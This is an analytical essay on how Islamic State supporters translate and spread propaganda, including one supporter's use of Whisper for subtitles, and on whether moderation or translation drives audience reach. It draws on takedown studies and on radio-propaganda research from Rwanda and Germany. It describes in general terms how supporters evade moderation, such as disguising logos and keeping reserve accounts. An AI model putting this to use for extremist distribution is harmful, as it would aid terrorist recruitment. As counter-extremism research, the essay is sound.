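Halummu posts newly translated material every few days, according to the Middle East Forum. Rau (2025), in *In Translation*, gives the best description of a small team, At-Tamkeen, a Bengali supporter outlet whose Facebook posts go back to 2022. It translates claims of responsibility for attacks, and every week it publishes Bengali versions of the editorials and infographics in *al-Naba*. Rau thought the work was of high quality. But At-Tamkeen leaves much of the newspaper in Arabic, which could be because the team is short of time or because it thinks nobody wants the rest.

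A weekly Amharic programme on a radio channel run by Islamic State supporters, which runs for an hour or more, reached its 165th episode in April 2023. At one episode a week, it must have started around the beginning of 2020, more than two years before the Islamic State released a 25-minute official video in Amharic aimed at Ethiopians.

Quality varies a lot. Ayad (2025), in *A decade after the ‘Caliphate’*, counted more than 93 active or partly defunct supporter outlets and found that some only recycled old content with poor design and translation. Awkward wording can also be deliberate. *The non-translation strategy in translating ISIS radical discourse* examines ISIS's practice of leaving religious terms in Arabic. Leaving *kuffar* (unbelievers) untranslated signals to readers that they are inside a community with its own vocabulary. Machine translation will usually produce the ordinary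 word unless instructed otherwise, though that is easy to fix.

Translators also argue over who is genuine. In August 2022 a Telegram channel accused the I'lam Foundation of working for infiltrators and another outlet of stealing Halummu's template. The channel quoted Halummu as saying that al-Hayat was the only official translator. Many new translations from unknown sources would lead to more of these disputes.

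### What happened in Bengali and Kurdish

In *Coordinating Through Chaos*, Ayad (2026) followed 500 accounts, channels and websites that support the Islamic State, mostly in December 2025 and January 2026. One Telegram channel posted more than 389 old Islamic State videos with Bengali subtitles between December and February. On Facebook, Bengali accounts had the highest engagement on unaltered Islamic State videos. One Bengali profile with about 13,000 followers drew 359,000 views in a month with eight clips from official videos.

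The Telegram channel gives a rough idea of how much work translation takes. Its 389 videos would run for about 56 hours at the average length of the official videos in Milton's collection. If a practised volunteer needs ten hours to translate and time the subtitles for one hour of film, the whole set would take 560 hours, or about two hours a day for three people over three months. The subtitles may well be older than the channel, in which case the work was spread over years. Either way, three volunteers could have given Bengali speakers a library almost half the size of the official video output that Milton collected from January 2015 to August 2016.

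A lack of AI did not keep the archive out of Bengali. But 560 hours of work is a lot to ask of sympathisers who have jobs and fear arrest, and in a language with fewer speakers there may be no volunteers. If a tool cut the job to 60 hours, one enthusiast could do it.

In the smaller Kurdish case, Ayad found four linked TikTok accounts that shared official and supporter material in Kurdish, mainly from *al-Naba* and the Amaq news agency. He had the impression that they had survived moderation because they posted in Kurdish rather than Arabic or English, but he did not measure how long accounts last in each language. Two accounts that claimed to belong to the Knights of Translation had a little over 3,000 and 800 followers. Somebody had translated the material and the platform had left it up, but the audience was still tiny compared with the perhaps 30 million or more people who speak Kurdish.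 Many Kurds remember the Islamic State as the army that besieged Kobani, and translating its propaganda can do little to change that.

### Could they read it, or did nobody remove it?

Two things could explain the Bengali numbers. Bengali speakers may have watched the material because they could at last understand it. Or Facebook may have had few people who could review Bengali posts, so videos that would have been removed elsewhere stayed up and collected views. The alarmed argument holds only if comprehension was the main cause. If moderation was the main cause, cheap translation helps a movement only where platforms are already failing to remove its posts.

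Ayad leans towards moderation as the explanation. He writes that Bengali supporters on Facebook seemed to face less moderation than supporters in other languages, and his 2025 report lists Kurdish, Pashto, Somali, Amharic, Russian, Filipino and Indonesian as other languages that platforms police poorly. Europol's experience makes this plausible, since its reviewers said they lacked the languages to deal properly with the growing volume of propaganda in Somali, Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Tajik and Uzbek. If the EU's police agency was short of readers in these languages, the platforms probably were too.

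Ayad probably uses "unaltered" to mean that nobody had blurred the group's logo or disguised the clip, as supporters elsewhere often do to get past moderators. A video that stays up with its logo showing has faced very little moderation. If some of these videos were literally unaltered, without even subtitles, their Bengali viewers were watching in Arabic, so understanding the language can't explain why they watched.

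Arabic speakers can follow the original soundtrack, so if understanding were the limit, the Arabic accounts in the same Facebook sample should have had the keenest audience, but they didn't. This is only suggestive, because Arab viewers may have seen these films ten years ago, and Arabic accounts may have to disguise their clips more often, which would take them out of the comparison.

In early 2025, At-Tamkeen offered the same Bengali translations on several services at once. Telegram and GemSpace, another messaging app, kept removing its accounts. On SimpleX, an app with very strong privacy, it was safe and had 153 members, some of them presumably researchers. Its material circulated much more widely on public Facebook pages. Since the translations were equally readable everywhere, this also hints that their reach depended on where they could stay up and how many people were already there.

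Some evidence would separate the explanations properly:

- Watch time for the same clip, posted by the same account with and without Bengali subtitles. Views won't do, because a platform counts a view within seconds, before subtitles have made any difference.
- Views per day online instead of total views. If Bengali clips collect ten times the views only because they stay up ten times as long, moderation explains the gap.
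- Dates. At-Tamkeen was posting on Facebook by 2022. If Bengali views jumped only after platforms cut back moderation in 2025, the supply of translations was not the trigger.
- What follows a purge. If Facebook removed the Bengali accounts and their followers regrouped around the same translators elsewhere, the translations were what they came for.

Platforms hold most of this data, so nobody outside them can run the first two comparisons well. Based on the public evidence, weak moderation looks about twice as likely as comprehension to be the main cause. Both probably contributed, since weak moderation in Bengali would have helped the movement less if it had had no Bengali material to post.

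### What supporters do with AI translation

The best-documented case is modest. *AI-powered Translation* (Bolpagni, 2025) describes a video that a user posted on 6 May 2025 in the main room of the Islamic State supporters' chat server, which had more than 10,800 users. A supporter outlet had already published over seventy videos in which a narrator reads *al-Naba* editorials in Arabic. Somebody used Whisper, OpenAI's free speech-recognition model, to transcribe one of them and translate it into English, then added the translation as subtitles. Another supporter praised the translation the same day.

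The target language was English, in which Halummu and its partners had already published for years. Bolpagni observes that platforms remove Arabic propaganda less often than English. Translating an Arabic item into English may therefore let more people understand it but make it less likely to stay online. If survival fell from 40% to 20%, each surviving English item would need twice as many views to match the Arabic total.

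Other cases surely exist. *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), Europol's yearly report on terrorism in the EU, has a passage on AI that covers chatbots and image, audio and video generators but doesn't mention translation. That might mean translation is rare, or only that it is hard to spot.

### How good the machines are in small languages

Machine translation into these languages is older than generative AI. Google Translate has covered Bengali since 2011, Tajik and Uzbek since 2014, and Pashto, Amharic and Kurmanji, the most widely spoken form of Kurdish, since 2016. Readers could get the gist of an *al-Naba* article long before chatbots. Language models add fluency and the ability to keep vocabulary and tone consistent across a long text.

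They do this best in languages with a great deal of text online. Bengali, with well over 200 million speakers, is in a fairly good position. Kurdish is harder because its writers are split between Kurmanji, mostly in Latin letters, and Sorani, in a form of the Arabic script. Oromo has even less text. Whisper has the same weakness with speech. It handles nearly 100 languages, but Bolpagni notes that it supports the less common ones poorly without further training. Whisper dates from 2022 and newer systems are better, so a failure from a year or two ago may no longer occur.

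Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a model would translate this material. FLORES, a standard test for small languages, consists of sentences from English Wikimedia pages such as news items and travel guides. An *al-Naba* editorial is formal Arabic full of scripture and of insults with a precise religious meaning. A model could do well on the travel guides and still mistranslate the theology, which would embarrass a movement that takes doctrine seriously. Native readers could test this directly by comparing machine translations of *al-Naba* editorials with At-Tamkeen's, without knowing which is which. The machine translations would probably come close in Bengali, but the result is much harder to guess for Oromo or Kurdish.

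This weakens the case for alarm, because AI translates best into languages that volunteers already cover, where readers have plenty to read. It does worst in languages with few volunteers, where new material would add most.

### What is left to gain

By the earlier arithmetic, an outlet that spends 70% of its hours translating could still publish 2.7 times as much if translation became ten times faster. At-Tamkeen could publish all of *al-Naba*. That would give its readers more of a newspaper they already follow, but the number of readers would grow much less than the number of pages.

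The bigger gain from AI translation may be resilience. The Media Line's *Why Are Jihadist Manuals Continuing To Reach Europe?* interviews specialists including Daniele Garofalo, who researches jihadist propaganda, and Lucas Webber, an analyst at Tech Against Terrorism. It treats translation networks as the most effective chokepoint, and Garofalo calls translators and language hubs multipliers. This is the strongest expert support for the view that language matters. But his remedy is to block the accounts that translate and adapt material, and those accounts also distribute it. When one is blocked, the movement loses followers and links as well as a translator. AI can replace the translator overnight, which makes arrests less damaging, but it can't restore the followers.

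The Khorasan branch is the strongest evidence that language was the gap. Its outlet, Al-Azaim, put real effort into Tajik, and in March 2024 Tajik gunmen killed more than 140 people at the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow, an attack the Islamic State claimed. Propaganda in Tajik may have helped to find such men, although many Tajik migrants in Russia read Russian and recruiters can approach them directly. Al-Azaim's advantage was that it had people who knew what angered Tajiks and wrote about it. A language model can translate an Arabic editorial into Tajik, but someone still has to decide which grievances to write about.

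Low internet access limits how much better translation can help these movements in some of the places where they fight. In 2025 only 13% of people in Chad used the internet, and fewer than 20% did in Mozambique, where the Islamic State has a branch. But 13% of Chad is still well over two million people, and a branch may need only a few hundred recruits. Material also reaches people offline, and Europol notes that jihadists in Africa often broadcast by radio, where a script in the local language is more useful than a subtitled film. In those places a preacher who speaks the language may already do the job without a language model.

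Moderators can use the same tools, and with text their task is easier. A rough translation is enough to tell whether a post praises a suicide bomber, while a propagandist needs one that people will want to read. With speech, propagandists can have the advantage. Software understands spoken Arabic well, which helps a supporter subtitle an Arabic sermon in Kurdish, but it is less reliable with spoken Kurdish, which a moderator needs it to understand when checking a Kurdish sermon. Moderators also can't see most of what happens on encrypted apps, so they can't translate it.

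Old videos are the easiest to catch, because hash matching compares the files regardless of the caption's language. Subtitles and cropping can defeat a crude match, but much of the Bengali material on Facebook still carried the group's logo. The Kurdish accounts on TikTok mostly reposted *al-Naba* and Amaq, two of the best-known brands in terrorist propaganda, so a reviewer who knew no Kurdish could have identified them with a free translation tool.

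## Measuring what takedowns cost a movement

Weak moderation probably did more than translation to give the Bengali videos on Facebook their audience. If so, strong moderation should shrink a movement's audience, and the Islamic State has been purged often enough since 2014 to show by how much. Twitter (now X) and later Telegram removed thousands of its supporters' accounts while the group kept publishing. Distribution changed abruptly and production much less, so these cases come close to the test set out at the start.

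### How removal works

The oldest method is to wait for a user to report a post, then have a reviewer check it against the platform's rules. This is slow. Facebook said the first user report of the Christchurch attack's live stream, in March 2019, came 29 minutes after the stream began and 12 minutes after it ended.

Classifiers are faster. These programs learn from labelled examples to estimate how likely a post or account is to break the rules, so they can catch material that nobody has seen before. But they need enough examples. Facebook said its software missed the Christchurch stream because the company had too few first-person recordings of real shootings to train it on. Classifiers can also go by behaviour. *Disrupting Daesh*, a study by Maura Conway and colleagues of the Islamic State's presence on Twitter, cites the company's figures for the first half of 2017. Twitter suspended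 299,649 accounts for promoting terrorism, and three quarters of them had not yet tweeted, so the software must have judged how people set the accounts up.

Hash matching detects copies of a file by comparing hashes, which are short strings of digits that software computes from files. An exact hash changes completely if one pixel changes, but a perceptual hash changes only a little when the picture changes a little. Software can therefore treat two files as the same if their perceptual hashes are close enough. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also blocks more innocent files, such as news reports that use the same footage. In June 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes, but not the files, through a common database. Each company decides what to do about a match.

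The Christchurch video tested this system severely. Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload. Up to 300,000 copies, or one in five, got past the filter and were removed later. Many uploaders had altered the video, on purpose or by recording it off a screen, and the companies shared hashes for more than 800 visibly different versions. Strangers spread the gunman's single video, and most of them belonged to no movement.

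Facebook's total covers only the copies it found. The company's best-known figure, from 2017, has the same flaw. Facebook said that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material it removed, it had detected 99% before any user reported it. The figure would still be 99% if Facebook had missed most of the material, because it counts only what the company removed.

Platforms also ban accounts, which usually deletes everything the account has posted. Police can help platforms find material. Europol's Internet Referral Unit, set up in July 2015, looks for newly released terrorist files and sends the links to the companies that host them. In CTC's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, a December 2019 interview, an official from the unit explains that Europol can't order a removal. The company checks the link against its own rules and decides whether to remove the file. National police and prosecutors can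 seize servers and arrest the people who run them.

Since June 2022 an EU regulation has also let national authorities order a company to remove a piece of terrorist content within one hour. The hour starts when the company receives the order, by which time the content may already have been online for a week. A company that systematically fails to comply can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The regulation covers only services that make content available to the public, so it doesn't apply to private messages.

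### What to measure

Removal totals are a poor measure of damage. Twitter suspended 1,210,357 accounts for promoting terrorism between August 2015 and the end of 2017, but a supporter who came back fifty times counts fifty times. Other measures are more useful:

- **Survival time** is how long an account, channel or link stays up.
- **Followers lost** is the gap between the audience an account had before its removal and the audience of its replacement.
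- **Time to recover** is how long the replacement takes to reach the old size, if it ever does.
- **Migration** is the movement of supporters to other platforms, usually smaller ones, and the share of the audience that goes with them.

Survival time matters because audiences take time to gather. A channel that gains *g* followers a day and lasts *L* days has *g* × *L* followers when the platform removes it. In another invented example, a channel that gains 20 followers a day has 6,000 if it lasts 300 days and 280 if it lasts 14. More or better material may raise *g*, but the short-lived channel would have to gain followers more than twenty times as fast to catch up. In practice, supporters reduce this loss by keeping reserve channels and telling followers where to go next.

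Analysts can also easily overestimate how long accounts survive. Suppose supporters open ten accounts a day, of which nine last one day and the tenth lasts 90 days. The average account lasts about ten days. On any given day, though, 99 accounts are online and 90 of them are long-lived, so an analyst who samples whatever is online will find an average lifespan of about 82 days. This makes moderation look much weaker than it is.

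Takedowns also provide only limited evidence about the bottleneck. In the formula for reach, a cut to any factor lowers the total, so a smaller audience after a purge doesn't by itself prove that distribution was the limit. A better test is whether supporters could make up the loss by posting more. If they posted more and still reached fewer people, extra material was a poor substitute for staying online. Coming back quickly shows that a movement is resilient, but it is little evidence about the bottleneck unless the audience comes back too.

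### Twitter, 2014 to 2017

Twitter began suspending Islamic State supporters in large numbers in September 2014. Berger and Morgan (2015), in *The ISIS Twitter Census*, started from 454 known supporters, collected the accounts they followed, and narrowed these down to 20,000 likely supporters. By January 2015 Twitter had suspended 678 of them. These were only 3.4% of the accounts, but they had far more reach than the rest. They averaged 1,995 followers, compared with 969 for the others, and other users had retweeted their latest 200 tweets about nine times as often.

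In February 2015 Berger and Morgan collected a new sample of just under 25,000 accounts. The average supporter now tweeted 18.8 times a day, up from 15.5, but received only 11.3 retweets from other supporters, down from 19.4. Supporters were also putting far more effort into rebuilding. Among accounts with fewer than 20,000 followers, the average user mentioned other supporters' accounts 40.3 times, up from 11.9, largely to advertise replacements for suspended accounts.

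Berger and Morgan stress that the two samples are not perfectly comparable. The second contained more accounts that didn't belong to supporters. Suspensions had already begun when the first was taken, so the comparison probably understates the damage. In one result that points the other way, the average number of followers among accounts with fewer than 20,000 nearly doubled, from 725 to 1,408, perhaps because supporters were crowding around the accounts that were left.

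By the summer of 2015, Islamic State supporters could easily replace suspended Twitter accounts. Berger and Perez (2016), in *The Islamic State’s Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, monitored roughly 1,000 mostly English-language accounts on a list that one supporter kept so that suspended users could find one another again. From late August to late September, about 1.8% of the accounts disappeared each day, nearly all through suspension. At that rate, half would have disappeared within about 38 days without replacements. But some supporters created accounts in bulk and gave them away, and one claimed to have more than 52,000. The average number of followers settled at around 350, in a network that would normally have grown.

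Berger and Perez then picked the four users who had returned most often under the same name. All four lost a large share of their followers over the period, and their new accounts rarely regained the old numbers, even when Twitter left them alone for several days. The sample is very small and was chosen because Twitter had suspended these users repeatedly, and some may have posted more cautiously after coming back. But they still had the same skills and access to the same videos, and they could replace an account quickly, so the hard part was rebuilding the audience.

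By early 2017 the losses were much larger. Conway and colleagues followed 722 accounts that supported the Islamic State and 451 that supported other jihadist groups, such as the Taliban and al-Shabaab. About 65% of the Islamic State accounts were gone within 70 days of their creation, compared with fewer than 20% of the others. The median Islamic State account had 14 followers, down from 177 in 2014. The actual losses were greater still, because Twitter removed many accounts before the researchers could record them.

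The group was losing its territory by then, and some followers would have drifted away without any suspensions. Other jihadists, including the Taliban, used the same platform in the same months under much lighter pressure, and their median account had 13 times as many followers as the group's. This comparison helps a little, but it can't isolate the effect of the suspensions, because the researchers picked those accounts for convenience and the Taliban were not losing a state at the time.

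On 3 April 2017, 153 accounts sent 842 tweets linking to that day's official propaganda releases, which supporters had uploaded to many different sites. By the end of the next day about two thirds of the accounts were gone, but the releases had already got out and supporters had opened a similar number of accounts for the next batch. The sites hosting the files also made most of their removals within days, and a link that survived that long usually stayed up. On 12 April, 72% of the links from early February were dead, as were 72% of those from early April, which had been online for about a week.

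*Digital Decay*, a report from George Washington University's Program on Extremism, found much the same among 1,782 English-language accounts active between February 2016 and May 2017. Most lasted less than 50 days, and the network attracted fewer followers over time. The programme warned against overstating what this meant for the wider fight against the group online, partly because supporters could move to other platforms.

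### Telegram, 2018 to 2020

Telegram introduced public channels in September 2015, and the Islamic State opened an official Arabic one within days. It had more than 16,000 followers when Telegram blocked it, along with dozens of others, after the Paris attacks that November. Supporters knew that by moving to Telegram they were giving up access to the public, which was on Twitter and Facebook. In a message quoted by Berger and Perez, one supporter complained that only the already convinced, or enemies looking for something to report, would join a Telegram channel, and advised others to "let Telegram be like an archive".

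Telegram deleted channels every day, but for years this did the network little lasting harm. Online Jihad's *Media Mujahidin on Telegram* (2019) argued that an earlier round of deletions had barely touched the network's core and had mostly inconvenienced commentators who could see only its edges. On 21 and 22 November 2019, Telegram and Europol ran a much larger operation. Belgian investigators led the police work against the group's online infrastructure, Spanish police arrested a suspected distributor, and Telegram kept deleting channels and bots for months afterwards.

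The best study of the effect of takedowns is *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. It uses 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups to compare the November 2019 takedown operation on Telegram with a smaller one in October 2018.

| | After October 2018 | After November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| New channels | 12 | 105 |
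| Average lifespan of a new channel | 302 days | 14 days |
| Posts per day in a new channel | 4.6 | 56.8 |

The 2018 operation had little effect. After the 2019 operation, the number of jihadist posts on Telegram fell sharply and was still low when the study ended. The table shows that supporters tried hard to recover, opening almost nine times as many channels and posting about twelve times as fast in each. But a new channel lasted only two weeks, which gave it little time to find an audience. The table may understate the gap in lifespan, because the 2019 operation probably cut short many of the channels from 2018.

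Posting fast doesn't prove that the network had plenty of new material, since people who reopen a channel can refill it from an archive. The existence of an archive also counts against the idea that material was scarce. Gluck (2020), in *Islamic State Adjusts Strategy to Remain on Telegram*, explains that supporters kept copies of their videos, photographs and news in private storage and used them to restock new channels.

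ISIS's official production seems to have continued as before despite the Telegram takedowns. *The decimation of Isis on Telegram is big, but it has consequences*, published on the website of the Syrian activist group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, reported no noticeable decline in dispatches and photo reports from ISIS's media headquarters. It also reported that even well-connected supporters found the material far harder to reach. Steady production alongside a collapse in distribution and a fall in access is what we would expect if the movement was limited by a step later than production.

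The size of the fall in audience is less certain. Gluck compared a full-length official video from early November 2019, which had 37,000 views on Telegram, with one from the group's West African branch in January 2020, which had just over 21,000, about 43% fewer. But these were different films, the second had probably had less time to collect views, and two videos are too few to establish a trend. Gluck thought the decline was real and was levelling off.

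Other observers thought the operation had achieved much less. *Telegram's anti-IS Campaign* (Criezis, 2020) contrasts Europol's statement that attempts to rebuild had failed with the accounts of researchers who saw supporters regroup quickly and keep publishing at a steady pace. One of them, Ayse Lokmanoglu, called the impact momentary. The two sides were mostly measuring different things. The sceptics had noticed that the network was still on Telegram and that *al-Naba* still came out each week. CREST, with far more data, found that the number of posts and the lifespan of channels had fallen and stayed down.

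Observers also lost sight of much of the network. Telegram deleted the accounts of volunteers who track the group, mistaking them for supporters, and one told Criezis that they had lost six months to a year of work in the purge. Part of any drop measured after a purge may therefore be activity that moved to places researchers were no longer watching.

Some of it certainly went to other apps. In *Telegram Deplatforming ISIS Has Given Them Something to Fight For*, Amarasingam saw supporters settle on the messaging apps TamTam and Hoop Messenger within about a week. But a technical advice group that supports the Islamic State told followers that TamTam was Russian malware, and the Europol official pointed out that nobody could be sure who was behind each new channel with a familiar name. A tool that makes more videos doesn't help followers work out which channels are real.

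### The action of 2024

In June 2024 European and American police, supported by Europol, took down the servers of the I'lam Foundation, the supporter outlet that published translations, and Spanish police arrested nine people. Ayad cites the 2019 and 2024 actions as proof that coordinated removal across platforms is possible.

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after study of the June 2024 police operation like CREST's. The closest evidence is ISD's survey at the turn of 2024 and 2025, in which Ayad looked at three websites linked to supporters of the Islamic State. Together they had just over 421,000 visits in the previous six months, a period that began around the time of the operation. That is about 2,300 visits a day, some of them from researchers and bots. Either these sites escaped the police or somebody rebuilt them quickly. We can't tell how many visitors the network lost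 because of the operation without a figure for the months before it.

### Who follows a banned group

Thomas and Wahedi (2023), two researchers at Meta, studied how a hate organisation's audience behaves after its core members are removed from Facebook. Their paper, *Disrupting hate*, examines six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of an organisation at once. They defined each organisation's audience as the users who had engaged with the removed members in the month before, or had seen more than four of their posts, and followed 26,359 of these users day by day.

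Their method, called difference in differences, relies on the six removals having come at different times. On any day, the researchers could compare people whose organisation had just been removed with people whose organisation was still there. A change in only the first group was probably caused by the removal, but a change in both groups, like the one during the George Floyd protests of 2020, was not.

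These users saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day before the removals and nearly half a post fewer afterwards, a drop of about a tenth. The drop remained when Thomas and Wahedi excluded everything the removed members had written. People who had seen little of the organisation changed most. Those who had seen the most of its content reacted by seeking out and posting more hateful material, but within two months they too were below their earlier level.

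Meta employed both authors and does not share the data on individual users, so outsiders can't check the result. The study covers only Facebook, so it can't show whether people looked for the organisation elsewhere. The removed members both wrote and distributed the propaganda, so removing them cut production and distribution together. The study does show that most of the audience saw hateful material in their feeds without searching for it, and when it stopped appearing they did not look for a replacement, at least on Facebook.

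HackerNoon's *How Hard Is It to Deplatform Online Hate Communities* presents a study that found the same split between casual and committed users on a harassment forum internet companies tried to force offline. The forum returned within weeks with about half its former activity. Roughly 87% of casual users had left, compared with half of the core members.

Migration to other platforms can work when a whole community moves together. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used panels of 112,705 American internet users to study the weeks in early 2021 when Parler, a social network popular on the American right, was offline. Activity rose on similar sites such as Gab and Rumble, and on fringe social media as a whole. In *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and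 Baronchelli (2023) found that users of the rival site Gettr were more likely to stay there if Twitter had banned them than if they still had a Twitter account. But Parler's users had legal alternatives that welcomed them, and an Islamic State supporter who loses a Facebook account does not.

The political scientist Tamar Mitts argues that differences between platforms' rules are the problem. A group banned from a strict platform can survive on a lenient one and use the ban as a grievance to rally its supporters there. It can also post milder material on the strict platform to draw new people to the lenient one. On this view, making one platform stricter achieves little while others stay lenient, so platforms should bring their rules closer together.

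Mitts mostly describes organisers and committed members, who migrate, while the two Meta researchers mostly describe the casual audience, which stays where it was and sees less of the movement's material. A movement that migrates keeps its organisation but loses most of its contact with strangers. That may not make it less dangerous. Amarasingam warns that those who remain in the movement often become more committed, and Conway and colleagues thought the smaller community on Telegram might be more devoted than the old one on Twitter.

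### When platforms ease off

If removal shrinks a movement's audience, the audience should grow again when platforms remove less. Several companies have cut moderation staff in recent years, and Meta announced looser rules in January 2025. ISD surveyed the Islamic State's supporters around the time of that announcement and again a year later.

For the second survey, Ayad analysed about 500 accounts, channels and websites: 350 Facebook accounts, 50 each on TikTok and Instagram, 45 channels and groups on messaging apps, and three websites. ISD had by then catalogued 94 supporter outlets, some of them defunct. He reports that individual accounts were getting higher engagement on terrorist content than ISD had recorded before. He also found that supporters were still getting past moderators by disguising logos, using coded language, keeping reserve accounts and posing as ordinary news outlets.

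Ayad writes that the cause of the rise is unclear and lists possible causes, including moderation gaps, how platforms work and changes in supporters' tactics. Summaries of his work are less cautious. ISD's *As platforms pull back moderation, Islamic State contents grows in reach* (2026) puts falling moderation and rising engagement in the same sentence. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026) states that the group's strategy works because platforms have gutted moderation, but also quotes the caveat and notes that no platform's policy on terrorism has changed.

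There is a decent case for the moderation explanation. If supporters' methods are the same and many of the most-watched videos are years old, the change probably came from the platforms, though it may not have been a change in moderation. Ayad found 105 Facebook accounts using a "professional mode" that provides audience statistics and, in some countries, a chance to earn money. The 96 that called themselves digital creators had more than 338,000 followers combined. A feature that helps any creator grow would help these accounts even if Facebook had kept every moderator.

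X's record doesn't fit well with the idea that cutting moderation staff slows takedowns. X had cut its staff earlier and more visibly than its rivals, yet Ayad's first survey found that it removed Islamic State accounts fastest, typically within 72 hours, while Facebook was slowest. His sample included only ten X accounts, however, and they may have been unusually blatant.

The surveys can't measure growth in the number of accounts either. ISD capped the second sample at 500, and both surveys list exactly 50 accounts on TikTok and 50 on Instagram, which look like quotas rather than full counts. Researchers found accounts through keyword searches and links from accounts they already knew, so they saw only those that had lasted long enough to be found. The rise in engagement is also based on what analysts had previously recorded, not on following the same accounts over time. The largest Facebook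 page in the first survey had about 20,000 views per video and a supporter outlet in the second had about 4,800, but the page had been collecting views for more than a year and the outlet for four months, so these figures can't show a trend.

The largest audience Ayad found belonged to an outlet that presents Islamic State news as neutral reporting, which had more than 286,000 subscribers on Telegram. It gained that audience by taking over an existing channel in October 2025, not by making new propaganda. A Muslim couple had been documenting their life on the channel, and ISD could not establish how the outlet took it over. Most of the subscribers had presumably joined for the couple, so the number doesn't show how many of them now read the claims of attacks.

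## Measuring reach when the message stays the same

Takedowns don't cleanly isolate the effect of distribution, because they remove material as well as audiences, provoke supporters into posting more, and happen when the police or a platform chooses. In a cleaner test, the message stays the same while people's access to it varies by chance.

If people who listen to a hate station commit more violence than people who don't, the station may have incited them, or they may have tuned in because they already shared its hatred. To separate these explanations, researchers look for what economists call a natural experiment, in which something cuts some people off regardless of their opinions, such as a hill between a village and a transmitter or a fault on a company's servers. If the two groups were otherwise alike, access probably explains any later difference in their behaviour.

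This design estimates the effect of distributing existing material more widely. It can't show what more material would have achieved, because nobody varied the amount. It also requires a mass audience and good records, so the best examples come from radio stations and Facebook rather than from clandestine groups.

### Rwanda's hills

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had taken over Rwanda's government led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu hardliners had founded a year earlier, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used the country's hills to estimate how much of the killing the station caused.

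He used software to predict, from the position and power of RTLM's two transmitters, whether an ordinary radio could pick up the signal in each 90-metre square of the country. That gave him the share of each village with reception. He then compared villages within the same commune, a district of roughly ten villages, and held constant their distance from the transmitter, their altitude and how hilly they were. The remaining differences in reception came mostly from whether a hill happened to block the signal. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised violence, mainly by militias, and 433,000 for violence by ordinary civilians.

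The estimate comes from an equation of this form:

**log(people prosecuted) = β × share of village with reception + controls**

He found a β of about 0.5, which means that full reception raised participation by about 65% compared with no reception (*e*^0.5 ≈ 1.65). Few villages had full reception. A more typical difference in coverage, one standard deviation or 23 percentage points, was associated with a 12% to 13% difference in participation. The state station, Radio Rwanda, broadcast much less extreme content, and its reception had no detectable effect, so the cause was probably RTLM's content and not radio in general.

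Militia violence also rose in villages near those with good reception. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 22,000 of the militia prosecutions to RTLM, 16,000 of them through neighbouring villages. Altogether he attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to the station.

The political scientist Scott Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, had already cast doubt on the idea that radio drove the genocide. He surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after a local official, a notable or a group of violent men approached them in person. Straus also noted that most of the killing happened before early May, while the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. But he had only four transcripts certain to be from the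 bloodiest month, so the early broadcasts may look milder than they were.

These findings are more compatible than they seem. The 15% who said radio had led them to take part is close to Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10%. A man recruited by a gang from the next village would truthfully say that the gang persuaded him, even if its leader had been listening to RTLM. Straus concluded that radio had "marginal and conditional effects", such as emboldening hardliners, and he still held that view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), after Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate had appeared.

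There is more serious reason to doubt the reception map. A technician told the international tribunal on Rwanda that RTLM's transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the one in the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott used figures from the state broadcasting agency that list the Muhe transmitter as ten times as powerful as the capital's. If the technician was right, the map is wrong for much of the country.

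Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception isn't the same as listening. Many Africans carried radios to the fields or listened together in bars, and one Rwandan militia member sat on the roof of his shop to hear RTLM, then climbed down to tell people the news. Random errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so they can't easily explain a positive result. Danning's more worrying finding is that adding reception to the model did not improve its predictions for villages left out of the calculation. An effect of 10% could be real but too small to improve predictions, or it could be a fluke. He also cites a later study of whole communes that found no significant link, although averaging over a commune removes most of the variation between villages that the original design relied on. Radio probably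 did increase participation by about a tenth, but that figure is imprecise.

### Germany in 1933 and 2016

Radio coverage in Germany expanded between 1928 and 1933, and the political content of broadcasts changed twice. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares towns with strong and weak radio signals through five elections. Until 1929 stations avoided politics. The government then introduced political news that favoured it and barred the Nazis and Communists from the air. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, he took control of the radio.

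The researchers estimate that without radio, the Nazis would have won 4.1 points more in the September 1930 election, about 22% of the vote instead of 18%. They lost almost a fifth of their potential vote because they were kept off the air while opponents broadcast against them. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, radio instead accounted for 2.9 points of their 43.9%, about a quarter of what they had gained since the previous election, in November 1932.

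Other things helped the Nazis in those five weeks, including the arrest of Communist leaders. But the arrests took place across the country, so they don't easily explain why the Nazi vote rose more in towns with a better signal. More importantly, the party's vote had already risen from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, during an economic depression, when it had no radio airtime.

Wider radio access could also hurt the Nazis. Adena and colleagues used medieval records of massacres of Jews, among other measures, to identify towns with a long history of anti-Semitism. In those towns, radio propaganda after 1933 increased both deportations, which until 1942 mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans, and open anti-Semitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*. It reduced both in towns where hostility to Jews had historically been low. A signal that the state would not punish anti-Semites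 could not alone have caused these reductions, so some listeners must have reacted against the message itself.

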